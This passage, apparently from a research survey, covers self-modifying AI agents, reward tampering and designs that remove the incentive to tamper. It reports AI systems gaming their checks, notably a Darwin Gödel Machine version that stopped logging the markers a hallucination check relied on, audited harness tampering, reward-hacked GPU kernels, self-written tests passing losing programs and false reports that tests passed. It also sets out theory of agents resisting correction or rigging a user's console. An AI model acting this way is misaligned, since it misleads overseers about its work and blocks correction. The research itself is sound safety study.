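Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens to the guarantee for realistic agents when the agent is only nearly perfect. They consider four imperfections. The agent may make slightly worse choices than the best available, have a slightly wrong goal, have slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discount the future too heavily. (They call agents with wrong beliefs "ignorant", which isn't the sense that Everitt and colleagues gave the word.)

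For each imperfection, they calculate the most future value the agent could be losing after t steps in which it was free to edit itself. Utility is between 0 and 1 at each step, so with a discount factor γ of 0.9, the agent can lose at most 10.

| What is wrong | Greatest loss after t steps | Example with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices worth up to ε less than the best | ε / γᵗ⁻¹, but never more than 1 / (1 − γ) | For ε = 0.01: 0.01 at step 1, 1.94 at step 51, the full 10 from step 67 |
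| A goal that is off by up to ε in any situation | 2ε / (1 − γ) | For ε = 0.01: 0.2 at every step |
| Beliefs that are off by up to ε in any probability | 2 / (1 − γ) − 2 / (1 − γ(1 − ε)) | For ε = 0.01: 1.65 at every step |
| Discounting by 0.9 when 0.95 is correct | Depends on both discount factors | About 8.5 out of a possible 20 at every step |

Only the first imperfection can make the loss grow. An agent with a slightly wrong goal or slightly wrong beliefs still chooses the best action according to that goal and those beliefs, so it won't make an edit that looks harmful to it, and its later versions do no worse than the first. The loss can still be large, as the last row shows, but self-modification doesn't increase it.

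The possible loss grows with time because the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose an edit will cause a loss of δ starting at step t. At step 1, the agent counts this as only γᵗ⁻¹δ. If its choices can be wrong by up to ε, it may make any edit for which γᵗ⁻¹δ ≤ ε, so δ can be as large as ε / γᵗ⁻¹. With γ = 0.9, a complete failure starting at step 67 is a loss of 10 at that step, but at step 1 it counts as 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096. That is within an error of 0.01, so a nearly perfect agent could make an edit that causes it to fail completely later.

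Heavier discounting makes the problem worse. With ε = 0.01, the agent could lose everything from step 9 onward if γ is 0.5, but only from step 918 onward if γ is 0.99. Cohen lists making agents short-sighted as a possible remedy for tampering, but doing so may worsen this problem.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will do this badly. They assume the agent can make any edit at any time and nobody can correct it. They also leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to edit itself. In their model, this knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent would reason about it with the same errors.

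The result about slightly wrong goals is reassuring only if the goal is nearly right in every situation, including ones that never came up in training. "Maximise observed reward" may match the intended goal throughout training, but it is off by 1 when the agent has taped over the camera and the room is filthy. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the formula allows a loss of 20, which is more than the agent could lose, so it guarantees nothing.

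### A hundred edits

Errors could accumulate over many edits. If each edit has a 0.99 probability of preserving the agent's goal, independently of the other edits, and nothing repairs a failure, the goal survives 100 edits with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Both conditions are strong assumptions. If the agent approves all its edits by one method that has a 99% chance of being sound, they would all succeed together with probability 0.99. Linked errors can also do more harm, since an edit that damages the agent's judgement makes later bad edits more likely. If a check catches and reverses nine out of ten failures, the chance that an edit does lasting damage falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and the goal survives 100 edits about 90% of the time.

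A check that compares each version only with the previous one can miss gradual drift. If each version may differ from the last by one point on some measure of behaviour, a hundred acceptable changes could add up to a difference of 100 points. *SAHOO* (2026), a method for monitoring models that improve themselves in cycles, therefore compares each version with the original model.

A program can also get worse through a series of updates that each pass a test. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten tasks and a test that has a time limit. The first program solves all ten tasks, but too slowly, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast on one task and breaks it on another. After five updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. This happens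 without any attempt to deceive. A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend occasional checks with a larger budget.

If the proposed updates can be any program, no automatic check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses a program that runs the check on itself and then works properly only if the check rejects it. Checks with fixed limits on running time and on the number of proposals avoid this problem, but they guarantee improvement only within those limits.

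Another problem arises when the agent can edit the procedure that approves its edits. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that such changes may invalidate earlier verification, so the safeguards need to be assessed again. The 90% figure in the calculation above assumes that the check still catches nine failures in ten at the hundredth edit.

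### When the goal's concepts change

An agent's goal refers to things in its world model, so a change to the model can change what the agent pursues even if its stated goal stays the same. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model that contains no atoms as such, its goal is no longer defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist in a model. Learning alone can cause such a crisis, but an agent that can rewrite its own world model could replace its whole ontology at once.

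In de Blanc's second example, which is small enough to solve, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. Moving the goal to the new right-hand end seems obvious, but de Blanc wanted a general method for making such changes.

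His method looks for two translations between the old model and the new one. The first gives each place in the new model a probability of matching each place in the old one, and the second does the same in reverse. If the translations are good, the agent can translate its position into the old model, predict the result of a move there, translate back, and get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives. The same process works in the other direction. A computer search adjusted both translations to make the differences between the predictions as small as possible.

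The best result from ten runs matched the ends of the old corridor with the ends of the new one, and matched the new middle place almost equally with the two old inner places. This preserved the agent's goal, with a utility of 1 for the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere. The same translation would have preserved a different goal less well. If the agent had assigned a utility of 1 to the second place from the left in the old corridor, the new middle place would have received a utility of about 0.5. The search also found several other solutions that no small adjustment could improve, so an agent that used it could end up with a goal that depended partly on where the search began. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models.

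One way to avoid such crises is to define the goal in terms of the agent's observations, which stay the same when the world model changes. AIXI does this by maximising the values in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the designers care about the world and the agent may manipulate the signal. The utility functions in the theorems on self-modification also avoid the problem because they score histories of actions and observations. The designers therefore have to choose between a goal that can lose its meaning when the world model changes and one that false inputs can satisfy.

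More recent work shows that some concepts are safe to translate. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two models that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden quantities. In both models, the hidden quantities account for everything that separate parts of the observations have in common. If each part of the observations is enough to determine a concept from one model, that concept can always be worked out from the other model's hidden quantities. For example, any large enough region of a gas at equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, one region reveals nothing more about another. De Blanc's agent might therefore keep its goal through the change to quantum physics if the goal referred to temperature directly rather than to atoms.

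Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition guarantees a translation, although their results still hold approximately when the conditions are nearly met. The results require the two models to make the same predictions, but the two corridor models predict different numbers of moves from one end to the other. No one has shown that a concept like human happiness meets the condition.

Herd and colleagues call this kind of change "representation drift". An agent might decide that cows count as pets and start protecting them, or that giving people heroin is a better way to make them happy. Herd and colleagues distinguish this from "motivation drift", in which the agent comes to want new things, as people do when they learn to like mushrooms. Making an agent's goals permanent would prevent motivation drift but make representation drift more dangerous, because the agent couldn't use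 what it has learned to interpret a goal that someone wrote down in advance.

People seem to be partly protected from representation drift because their values spread. A Christian who loses their faith often still believes in helping the poor, because helping has become valuable to them in itself. An agent that learned this way would keep many of its values when one concept changed, but its motivations could drift, and it could come to value the feeling of success. Herd and colleagues conclude that each approach reduces some risks and increases others. Their argument is informal and relies heavily on analogies with people, but it is a good reason not to treat a permanently fixed goal as a complete solution.

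They also describe a deliberate version, "representation hacking", in which an agent that values fluffy rabbits simulates some because real ones are too much trouble. A realistic agent would do this only if it understands its goal to include simulated rabbits. The designers would have to exclude simulated rabbits when they define the goal.

### An agent that guards the right goal

The same abilities can help if the agent starts with the right goal. If the gridworld's initial settings had correctly rewarded diamonds, an agent that maximised observed reward would still flip the rock parameter and gather everything, for an observed reward of 3 a step. A realistic agent would stay off the tile, because by its current settings the result would be worth −1 a step, while the diamond alone is worth 1. It could also use access to its own code to make backups, add checks, or repair damage that would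 otherwise change its goal.

Such protection could last a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction would make errors in a stored goal extremely unlikely even over millions of years, and that copies in many places would protect it from local accidents. These measures work well against errors in copying the goal but less well against errors in rewriting it, because a perfect copy of the words "keep people happy" doesn't determine how an agent with a later world model will interpret them.

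A careful agent might also make fewer edits to itself. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AI systems capable of improving themselves would have good reasons not to, because an improved version would threaten the original just as AI systems smarter than people threaten people. This is plausible for an agent that foresees the danger and can't be sure its successor will share its goal. The same reasons apply to agents with bad goals, so they could slow those agents' self-improvement, but they wouldn't make the goals any better.

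Researchers call an agent's properties "tiling" if they carry over from each version to the next. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve successors with similar goals, and found a logical obstacle. An agent that acts only on proofs would want to know that whatever its successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent logical system can't prove this about itself in general. The agent can most easily trust a successor that uses a weaker system, and that successor would then have to trust one with a still weaker system. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, note that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketch basic results for agents that maximise expected utility. So an agent doesn't have to make its successors weaker to trust them, but there is still no general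 guarantee for agents that make mistakes.

### When self-modification does harm

Whether self-modification is harmful depends on the agent's goal and on how it evaluates its edits.

| Starting goal | How the agent evaluates edits | Likely effect of self-modification |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Foresees the results, judges them by its present goal and chooses well | Protects the goal |
| Right | The same, but with small errors in its choices | Losses can grow unless something outside the agent corrects them |
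| Right | Ignores how edits will change its behaviour | May damage itself for a small gain |
| Wrong | Foresees the results and judges them by its present goal | Keeps the wrong goal and resists correction |
| Wrong | Ignores how edits will change its behaviour | Accepts correction, but may also damage itself |
| Right or wrong | Judges the future by the goal it will have then | Adopts a goal that is easy to satisfy |

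An agent whose only goal is a high observed reward belongs in the fourth row. It keeps that goal and modifies itself to raise the reward. Changes to the world model can affect an agent in any row.

Self-modification is unlikely to fix a wrong goal by itself. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that people sometimes question their values and try to change them, but that AI systems are unlikely to change themselves in the ways we would want by default. An agent that wants rocks and considers whether to keep wanting them will judge by how many rocks it would get. An agent has a reason to seek correction only if its present goal already includes getting the goal right, for instance if it wants what the user wants and knows it may be wrong about what that is.

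An agent's foresight therefore makes a good goal safer and a bad one harder to repair. Everitt and colleagues see choosing between the two kinds of agent as deciding whether to protect the reward function from accidents or let the user change it. While designers are still finding mistakes in an agent's goal, being able to change it is probably more important.

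## What happens in AI systems that edit themselves

The idealised agents in the theory can choose their next goal directly. Existing self-improving systems rarely change anything that is plainly a goal. Most of them are coding agents, which combine a language model with software that lets it read files, run commands and write programs. This surrounding software, the harness, contains the agent's prompts, tools and memory, and the code that decides its next step. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, write an agent as A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the harness. In most current systems, version t is

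Aₜ = (θ, Σₜ),

so the harness changes from one version to the next and the weights stay the same. Some systems also retrain the weights, but this takes far more computing power.

A typical edit to the harness lets the agent replace one line of a file without rewriting the rest, or makes it attempt a task several times and pick the best attempt. The closest thing to a goal in the harness is the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before each conversation. Anything else the agent pursues comes from its training, and edits to the harness don't change that training. In the theory's terms, these systems mostly modify their policy, not their utility function.

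In most current systems, a test outside the agent determines which edits are kept. The theory's hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents instead rank edits themselves, each with its own formula.

### Selecting versions by score

Engineers can almost never get the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires, so they run each new version of the system on a set of tasks and use the scores to choose which versions to develop further. Ren and colleagues call this "evaluate-and-select".

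Self-editing recreates the reward problem among versions of the agent. The score determines which versions are used to make later ones, much as reward determines which behaviour becomes more frequent. An edit can raise the score by making the agent better or by changing how the score is produced, and selection favours the higher score either way.

Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks and proposes ten edits. Nine each let it solve two more tasks. The tenth solves nothing new but makes the test count ten failures as successes. That version scores 60 and the others score 52, so the tenth wins and its descendants inherit the false count. This can happen even if no version has a high score as its goal, and the tenth edit may simply have been a mistake. Even if such mistakes are rare, a long run of edits may well include one. *Veritas* (2026) describes the result as a loop that optimises the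 flaw in the test instead of the task.

### A perfect score on a hallucination check

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) presents the best-known system of this kind. The system starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of every working version. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and few children. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The modified version, its child, then takes the same test. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because weak versions sometimes have strong descendants.

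After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the procedure for choosing parents stayed the same throughout. Much of the gain was real. When the researchers tested a newer model on a larger set of tasks, it solved 19% with the first harness and 59.5% with the best one.

The researchers then tried the method on a different problem. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result as plain text without running anything. For example, it might report that all tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers scored each version from 0 to 2 on how well it prevented this. Whenever the model really used a tool, the harness wrote special markers into the log. The check looked for these markers in the model's own text, where they showed that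 the model was making up a tool call.

One version scored 1.67 with real improvements, such as removing invented tool results from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, but the model still invented tool calls. That version had stopped logging the markers the check relied on, despite instructions not to change them, so the check could not detect the invented calls.

This is tampering with the scorer's input, since the checking code was intact but no longer received the information it needed. It is less clear whether the agent was aiming for the score, because the edit replaced the markers with a tidier log format and may have been a careless redesign. The explicit instruction makes that less likely, but a high score would have given the version an advantage in either case.

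The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, but this did not prevent the false perfect score. They report that this sort of behaviour was more frequent when agents could see the code.

### An audit of five systems

A single case doesn't show how common such edits are. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, September 2026) looked for them in the published records of five systems. Four of the systems revise agents or their workflows, and one of these, HyperAgents, can also rewrite the routine that proposes its edits. The fifth, ScientistOne, automates research. It does not change its own harness, but its agents can edit their workspaces and shared settings.

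| System | Rounds with at least one suspect edit | Suspect edits per round | Suspect edits still present in the final best agent, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Records don't allow a count |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

Wang and colleagues count any edit that breaks one of seven conditions, such as that a record must match the event it describes, an action must stay within its permissions, and no required part may be missing. They deliberately leave out the agent's intention and whether the edit helped its score, so these are not rates of cheating on a test. Evaluation code accounted for 59% of the findings in HyperAgents and 38% in AFlow. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the largest share was in code that records results, and in ADAS it was in code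 that runs the agent.

The auditor was a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. To measure its reliability, the researchers had another model insert pairs of edits into real code changes. Both edits in a pair went in the same place and seemed to serve the same purpose, but only one was tampering. Luna located 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

Even this error rate could account for much of the findings. If a round contains ten harmless edits and Luna flags each with a probability of 6.3%, it will flag at least one in about 48% of such rounds. The real figure is probably lower, because the harmless edits in the trial closely resembled tampering and most ordinary edits don't. On the other hand, Luna missed a quarter of the tampering. The audit is good evidence that these edits occur in every system it covered, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

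A more worrying finding is that suspect edits from the first ten rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents were still in the final best agents after 80 to 100 rounds. Each new agent begins as a copy of its parent's code, so an edit stays until something removes it. Harmless edits would last for the same reason, so persistence alone doesn't show that tampering gave an agent an advantage. To show that, researchers would have to compare how often tampering and harmless edits survive.

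Agents can also interfere with an evaluation without editing themselves. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation changed evaluation settings. METR investigated and concluded that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked.

### Research agents that gamed their tests less

Self-improvement can also coincide with less gaming. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that improves agents for machine-learning research. An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which works on a fixed set of research tasks with a fixed budget. The system keeps the rewrite only if the inner agent's average grade goes up. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed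 over two years.

The researchers then tested the agents on a kind of task that had not been used to select them. Each agent wrote kernels for graphics processors and tried to make them fast in an isolated speed test. The researchers put the kernels into programs that train neural networks and checked how much of the speed gain remained. By this measure, the first agent hacked its reward in 55% of 38 cases, an agent from the middle of the run in 39%, and the final agent in 32%. The human-designed agent did so in 39%.

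The counts are 21, 15 and 12 cases, with 15 for the human-designed agent. The three-case difference between the final agent and the human-designed one could easily be chance. The drop from 21 to 12 is more convincing, although it comes from a single line of agents.

### What could explain the difference

The two studies partly measure different things. The audit covers improper edits anywhere in the harness, while the kernel test measures how often a finished agent games a task. So an agent could do badly on the audit and well on the kernel test.

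The way AIDE² selects versions may also matter. The inner agent sees a public score for each task while it works, but AIDE² selects versions by their grade on private data that the agent never sees. A trick that raises only the public score therefore doesn't help a version get kept. Also, a separate agent made the rewrites in the main run, whereas versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine edit their own code.

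Some of the rewrites may have reduced gaming directly. Whenever the final agent requests code, it adds a reminder that private data will decide the score and that robust solutions are better. It also has a rule against choosing solutions with a single lucky score, but the researchers replayed its past choices and found that the rule had never changed any of them, so it can't be the cause. They do not identify which rewrites lowered the rate of gaming.

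Another rewrite affected the scoring itself. On one task, the private scoring program crashed on every test case if any single case failed, and the final agent's code includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the faulty evaluation and did not exploit it. The repair was useful, but it could also raise the agent's grade, so it reveals little about the agent's goal. It does show that an edit to scoring code can be legitimate, which makes such edits harder to audit.

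*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the same company, supports the idea that private grading matters. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the tests that combined those features. For example, the visible tests in a database task checked joining and grouping tables separately, while the hidden ones required both at once. Nearly all the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones.

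More attempts did not reliably close the gap. Keeping the version with the best visible score sometimes widened the gap, because an early version that fitted only the visible tests could remain the highest-scoring one. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so AIDE² may have reduced gaming partly by making its agents more competent. However, the agents in *SpecBench* did not edit themselves, and their failure to combine features may be poor engineering rather than an attempt to game the tests.

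### Agents that write their own tests

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly what happens when an agent controls its own standard of success. Language models wrote programs to play old Atari games, and in each of ten rounds a model could rewrite both its program and the tests that judged it. The models' tests often gave nearly full marks to programs that played terribly. In *Pong*, GPT-5.5's tests gave its program a perfect score of 1.00, but the program lost every game 21–0, slightly worse than random play.

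The researchers then tried several ways of deciding whether to accept a new version. In one, they ran the model's own tests on the new program and restored the previous version if it failed. In another, they compared the old and new programs on hidden games and told the model only "accept" or "reject". In a third, they used the same hidden games but showed the model the scores. The table gives the final scores in *Breakout*, where random play gets 1.7 points and a person gets about 30.

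| Model | No check | Model's own tests | Hidden outside check | Outside check with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | Ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

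The hidden check gave the best result for every model, though it tied once. The comparison with the model's own tests is the most informative, because both methods could restore an earlier version and differed only in the source of their evidence. Each figure averages three runs, and some varied widely, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on what an agent's own evidence can do. Let α be the chance that a check rejects a good version and β the chance that it accepts one that has got worse. Let TV measure how different the visible evidence looks in the two cases, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinguishable. Then

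α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

If the total variation distance is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more. Asking the agent to examine the same evidence more carefully can't lower this minimum. An outside check helps only if it provides evidence that distinguishes the two cases.

The outside check in these experiments also accepts small losses, because scores are noisy. It compares each version only with the previous one, so it can miss gradual drift.

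Designers may still want the tests to improve along with the agent. Pu and colleagues suggest scoring the same frozen versions of the agent with the old tests, the new tests and a protected reference, to see which decisions change and whether the changes are right. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that lets its evaluators evolve but promotes a new one only after comparing it with correct answers that don't depend on any evaluator.

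Ren and colleagues remove task scores from the loop. Their system makes several edits to the same parent, compares the resulting code and merges the parts that work together. Simple automatic checks confirm that the new version runs. On 60 programming tasks, its success rate rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, compared with 86.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Since the system doesn't use task scores to select edits, an edit can't survive by inflating one. But the underlying model still decides which edits to keep, so any systematic errors in its judgement could build up.

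### Safe behaviour and out-of-date scores

A version can pass a fair test and later become unsafe when conditions change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (October 2026), using programs that must check that a user has permission before acting. The original program checks every time. To save money, an edited version stores the answer and checks again only when the user's access token changes. This works until the service introduces delegated permission, which the person who granted it can withdraw without changing the user's token. After a withdrawal, the edited program keeps acting without permission, while the original still behaves correctly.

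The researchers made a change of this kind after four rounds of editing. By then, GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 24 programs that passed all the earlier tests, and 22 of them were unsafe under the new rules. Programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often refused work that the rules allowed, and those by Qwen3 Coder remained correct.

A second experiment used parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system to run 48 separate histories of edits. When the system selected programs by their old scores, an unsafe program was still in use after 100 rounds in 22 histories, even though the archive already contained a correct one in each. The unsafe program needed fewer resources to run, and its old score still rated it as safe. In a 60-round comparison, rescoring the archive under the new rules left no program in use that the original tests found unsafe, but tests with new combinations of events still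 found three.

A failed test doesn't necessarily stop an unsafe program either. Many systems keep the current version when they reject every replacement, even if the current version has failed too. In each of 14 such cases, this rule left the unsafe program running, while returning to the original program restored safety.

The choice of which program to edit next also affected recovery. Starting from the same 42 failures, six rounds of editing the failed program left 14 unsafe, while editing the original left one. Most of that difference came from one of the three models that made the edits. In the main study, systems that ran full checks, or that returned to an earlier program that still passed, ended with correct programs and saved over 43% of running costs, not counting the cost of the checks.

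These experiments start with a correct program and assume correct tests, so they can't show what happens when nobody knows the right answer. The unsafe programs stayed in use because the system kept using an old measurement, and this didn't require any agent to have a bad goal.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Edits to a system prompt come closer to changing an agent's values. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, November 2026) describes six language models that started with an empty system prompt and could rewrite it repeatedly. The models could test each draft in conversations with a copy of themselves and decide when to stop. In a third of the 54 runs, the model was asked to improve itself, in another third it was asked to make itself happier, and in the rest it had no assigned goal.

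Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, usually from the first version. No model wrote a prompt that included deception or power as a value. The wording was less stable, and 22 runs dropped at least one of four main groups of value words at some point. One GPT-4o run kept the shared values through 101 versions, although about 30% of the words in each new prompt were new.

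To see whether the rewrites improved anything, Stroganov had models answer the same question under an old prompt and its replacement. The same model, using the old prompt, then judged the two answers without knowing which was which. A preference counted only if it held when the answers appeared in the opposite order.

| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
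|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-4o described its rewrites as major advances, but none made a reliable difference to its answers. GPT-5.1's rewrites more often made its answers worse, apparently because its prompts grew long and its answers wordy. Claude Opus 4.5 did better, but mostly when its first prompt replaced an empty one. It rejected 71.6% of its own drafts, compared with 3.6% for GPT-4o. None of the models' 631 notes on their improvements mentioned that a difference between two versions might be due to chance.

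Of these experiments, the happiness runs come closest to offering a model an easier goal. Only 31% of the prompts in those runs mentioned the user, compared with almost every prompt in the improvement runs. GPT-5.1 gave itself a growing list of permissions to feel content, including the assurance that "there is no scoreboard". This only loosely resembles the hedonistic agent's switch to a goal that is easy to satisfy, because the models were following an instruction and the new text did not change how anyone scored them.

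The stable values are only weak evidence that models protect their goals. Each model's weights stayed the same while it rewrote its prompt, and when Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting, each model's final prompts matched its own answers better than they matched any other model's answers. A model that repeated its trained habits would have produced the same result. A stronger test would let a model change its own weights, then compare both its behaviour and its description of its values before and after the change.

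## Designs that remove the incentive to tamper

Designers can build an agent that would gain nothing by tampering, while outside checks on a self-editing system try to catch tampering after it happens. An agent has an incentive to tamper only if a causal path runs from its action through the reward mechanism to its reward, so designers can remove the incentive by cutting every such path. Everitt and colleagues prefer this to isolating or encrypting the reward process, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find a way around most defences.

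Most of these designs use one of two techniques. The agent can judge the future by a reward function already in place, which its later actions can't change. Or it can aim at something hidden, such as what the user really wants, which it can learn about but not alter.

### Planning with the current reward function

At step k, a standard agent picks the plan with the highest expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …,

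so it gains if its actions make the later settings more generous. The simplest remedy is to score every future state by the present settings:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + ….

The agent can't change Θₖ, because those settings are in place before it acts. This removes the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂.

A longer path, A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, remains because new settings would change what the agent does next. The realistic agent takes this path into account, which is why it protects its reward function. The ignorant agent leaves the path out, so a change to the settings doesn't affect how it scores any plan. It therefore has no reason to seek a correction, prevent one or alter the settings itself.

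In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the user's tile is directly below the agent's starting square. Suppose the agent has 20 steps left, needs 8 to bring in both rocks by the direct route past the user, and would need 10 to walk around. By its initial settings, the direct route is worth 2 × 12 = 24 and the detour 2 × 10 = 20, so it takes the direct route. The user corrects it on the way, and it plans again with the new settings and gathers the diamond. But if the user stood one step off the route, visiting the user would take two extra steps and lower the total by 4. The agent wouldn't do it, so the design relies on the user being able to reach the agent.

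It also needs two assumptions about the reward function:

- **It is private**, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Suppose a cleaning robot shows its settings on a screen, and people move the furniture only when the screen says "bedroom". The robot then has a reason to change the setting just to get the furniture moved.
- **It is state-based**, meaning that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on what the settings will be. A function that deducted a point for every later change to the settings would give the agent a reason to resist correction.

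Even when both hold, the agent doesn't prepare for a change of goal. It can push objects but not pull them, so if it pushes a rock into a corner before the correction comes, the rock stays there.

Two common training methods may already differ in how they treat such changes. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming the best known action will follow, whereas SARSA uses the action that actually follows. Everitt and colleagues therefore think Q-learning may tend to produce ignorant agents, while some variants of SARSA may tend to produce realistic ones.

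### Screening what the agent learns from

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the idea of judging by present values to deep reinforcement learning. Its method treats each new experience as a possible change to the agent. It trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it. It then uses the original agent's reward predictor and critic to score each copy's behavior. If the copy that learned from the new experience scores worse, the original agent discards that experience.

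One version of the rocks-and-diamonds world has a switch that changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10, while the intended reward is still higher for diamonds. The agent first learns in a world without the switch, so it expects −1 for a rock. When it later observes a 10, a copy of the agent that learns from this observation starts to collect rocks. The original agent's reward predictor gives that behaviour a low score, so the original agent never learns from the 10.

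The screened agents performed about as well as agents trained on the intended reward, here and in three other gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. Ordinary agents exploited the faulty rewards. Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the scores are always within ε of the true intended return, accepting any one experience can lower that return by at most 2ε compared with rejecting it.

The method needs some initial experience without tampering, or the reward predictor will learn the wrong thing from the start. In the gridworlds, the researchers got this by removing the opportunity to tamper. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they rarely triggered the faulty reward. In most experiments, the method also tested the copies in the true environment, which would be risky outside a simulation.

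This agent resembles the realistic agent more than the ignorant one, because it predicts how learning would change its behaviour and judges the result by its current values. If its initial experience had wrongly led it to favour rocks, it would probably reject the designers' correction too.

### Learning the intended reward from the user

An agent can also try to maximize the intended reward function Θ\* and treat the user's corrections, ratings and demonstrations as evidence about it. The agent's actions can't change Θ\*, so it can't gain reward by altering the goal itself. Its actions can still influence the evidence, but Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions similar to the ones above, its only reason to do this is to make the evidence more informative about Θ\*.

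If this agent knows that the user's corrections are trustworthy, it seeks them out, unlike the ignorant agent, which only accepts them. In the gridworld, this agent goes to the user as soon as it can and then gathers the diamond.

Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds, with a reward of +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock, or to want rocks, with the signs reversed. If it finds out which, it can earn 1 per step from the diamond or 2 from the two rocks, an average of 1.5. If it doesn't, anything it brings in is worth 0 on average, so asking is worth 1.5 per step.

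If the agent could rig the user's console to always answer "rocks", its expected gain would depend on how its designers told it to interpret the answers.

| What the agent does | It knows that a rigged answer means nothing | It treats every answer as honest |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the user | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Rigs the console | 0 | 2 |
| Doesn't ask | 0 | 0 |

The agent in the last column rigs the console because it expects this to convince it that the user wants rocks, which make reward easier to earn.

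The designers have to supply the rule for interpreting the user's answers. This rule is the likelihood P(D | Θ\*, S, A), the probability of the user's data D given the intended reward function Θ\*, the state S and the agent's action A. The agent can't learn this rule from experience because it never observes Θ\*. Designers can assume that users act roughly rationally to get what they want, but this assumption doesn't describe data that the agent has tampered with.

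The agent may also go to harmful lengths to get information, for instance by interrogating the user. If the likelihood is wrong, it may decide that a genuine correction is uninformative and ignore it.

### Asking what a safe policy would have led to

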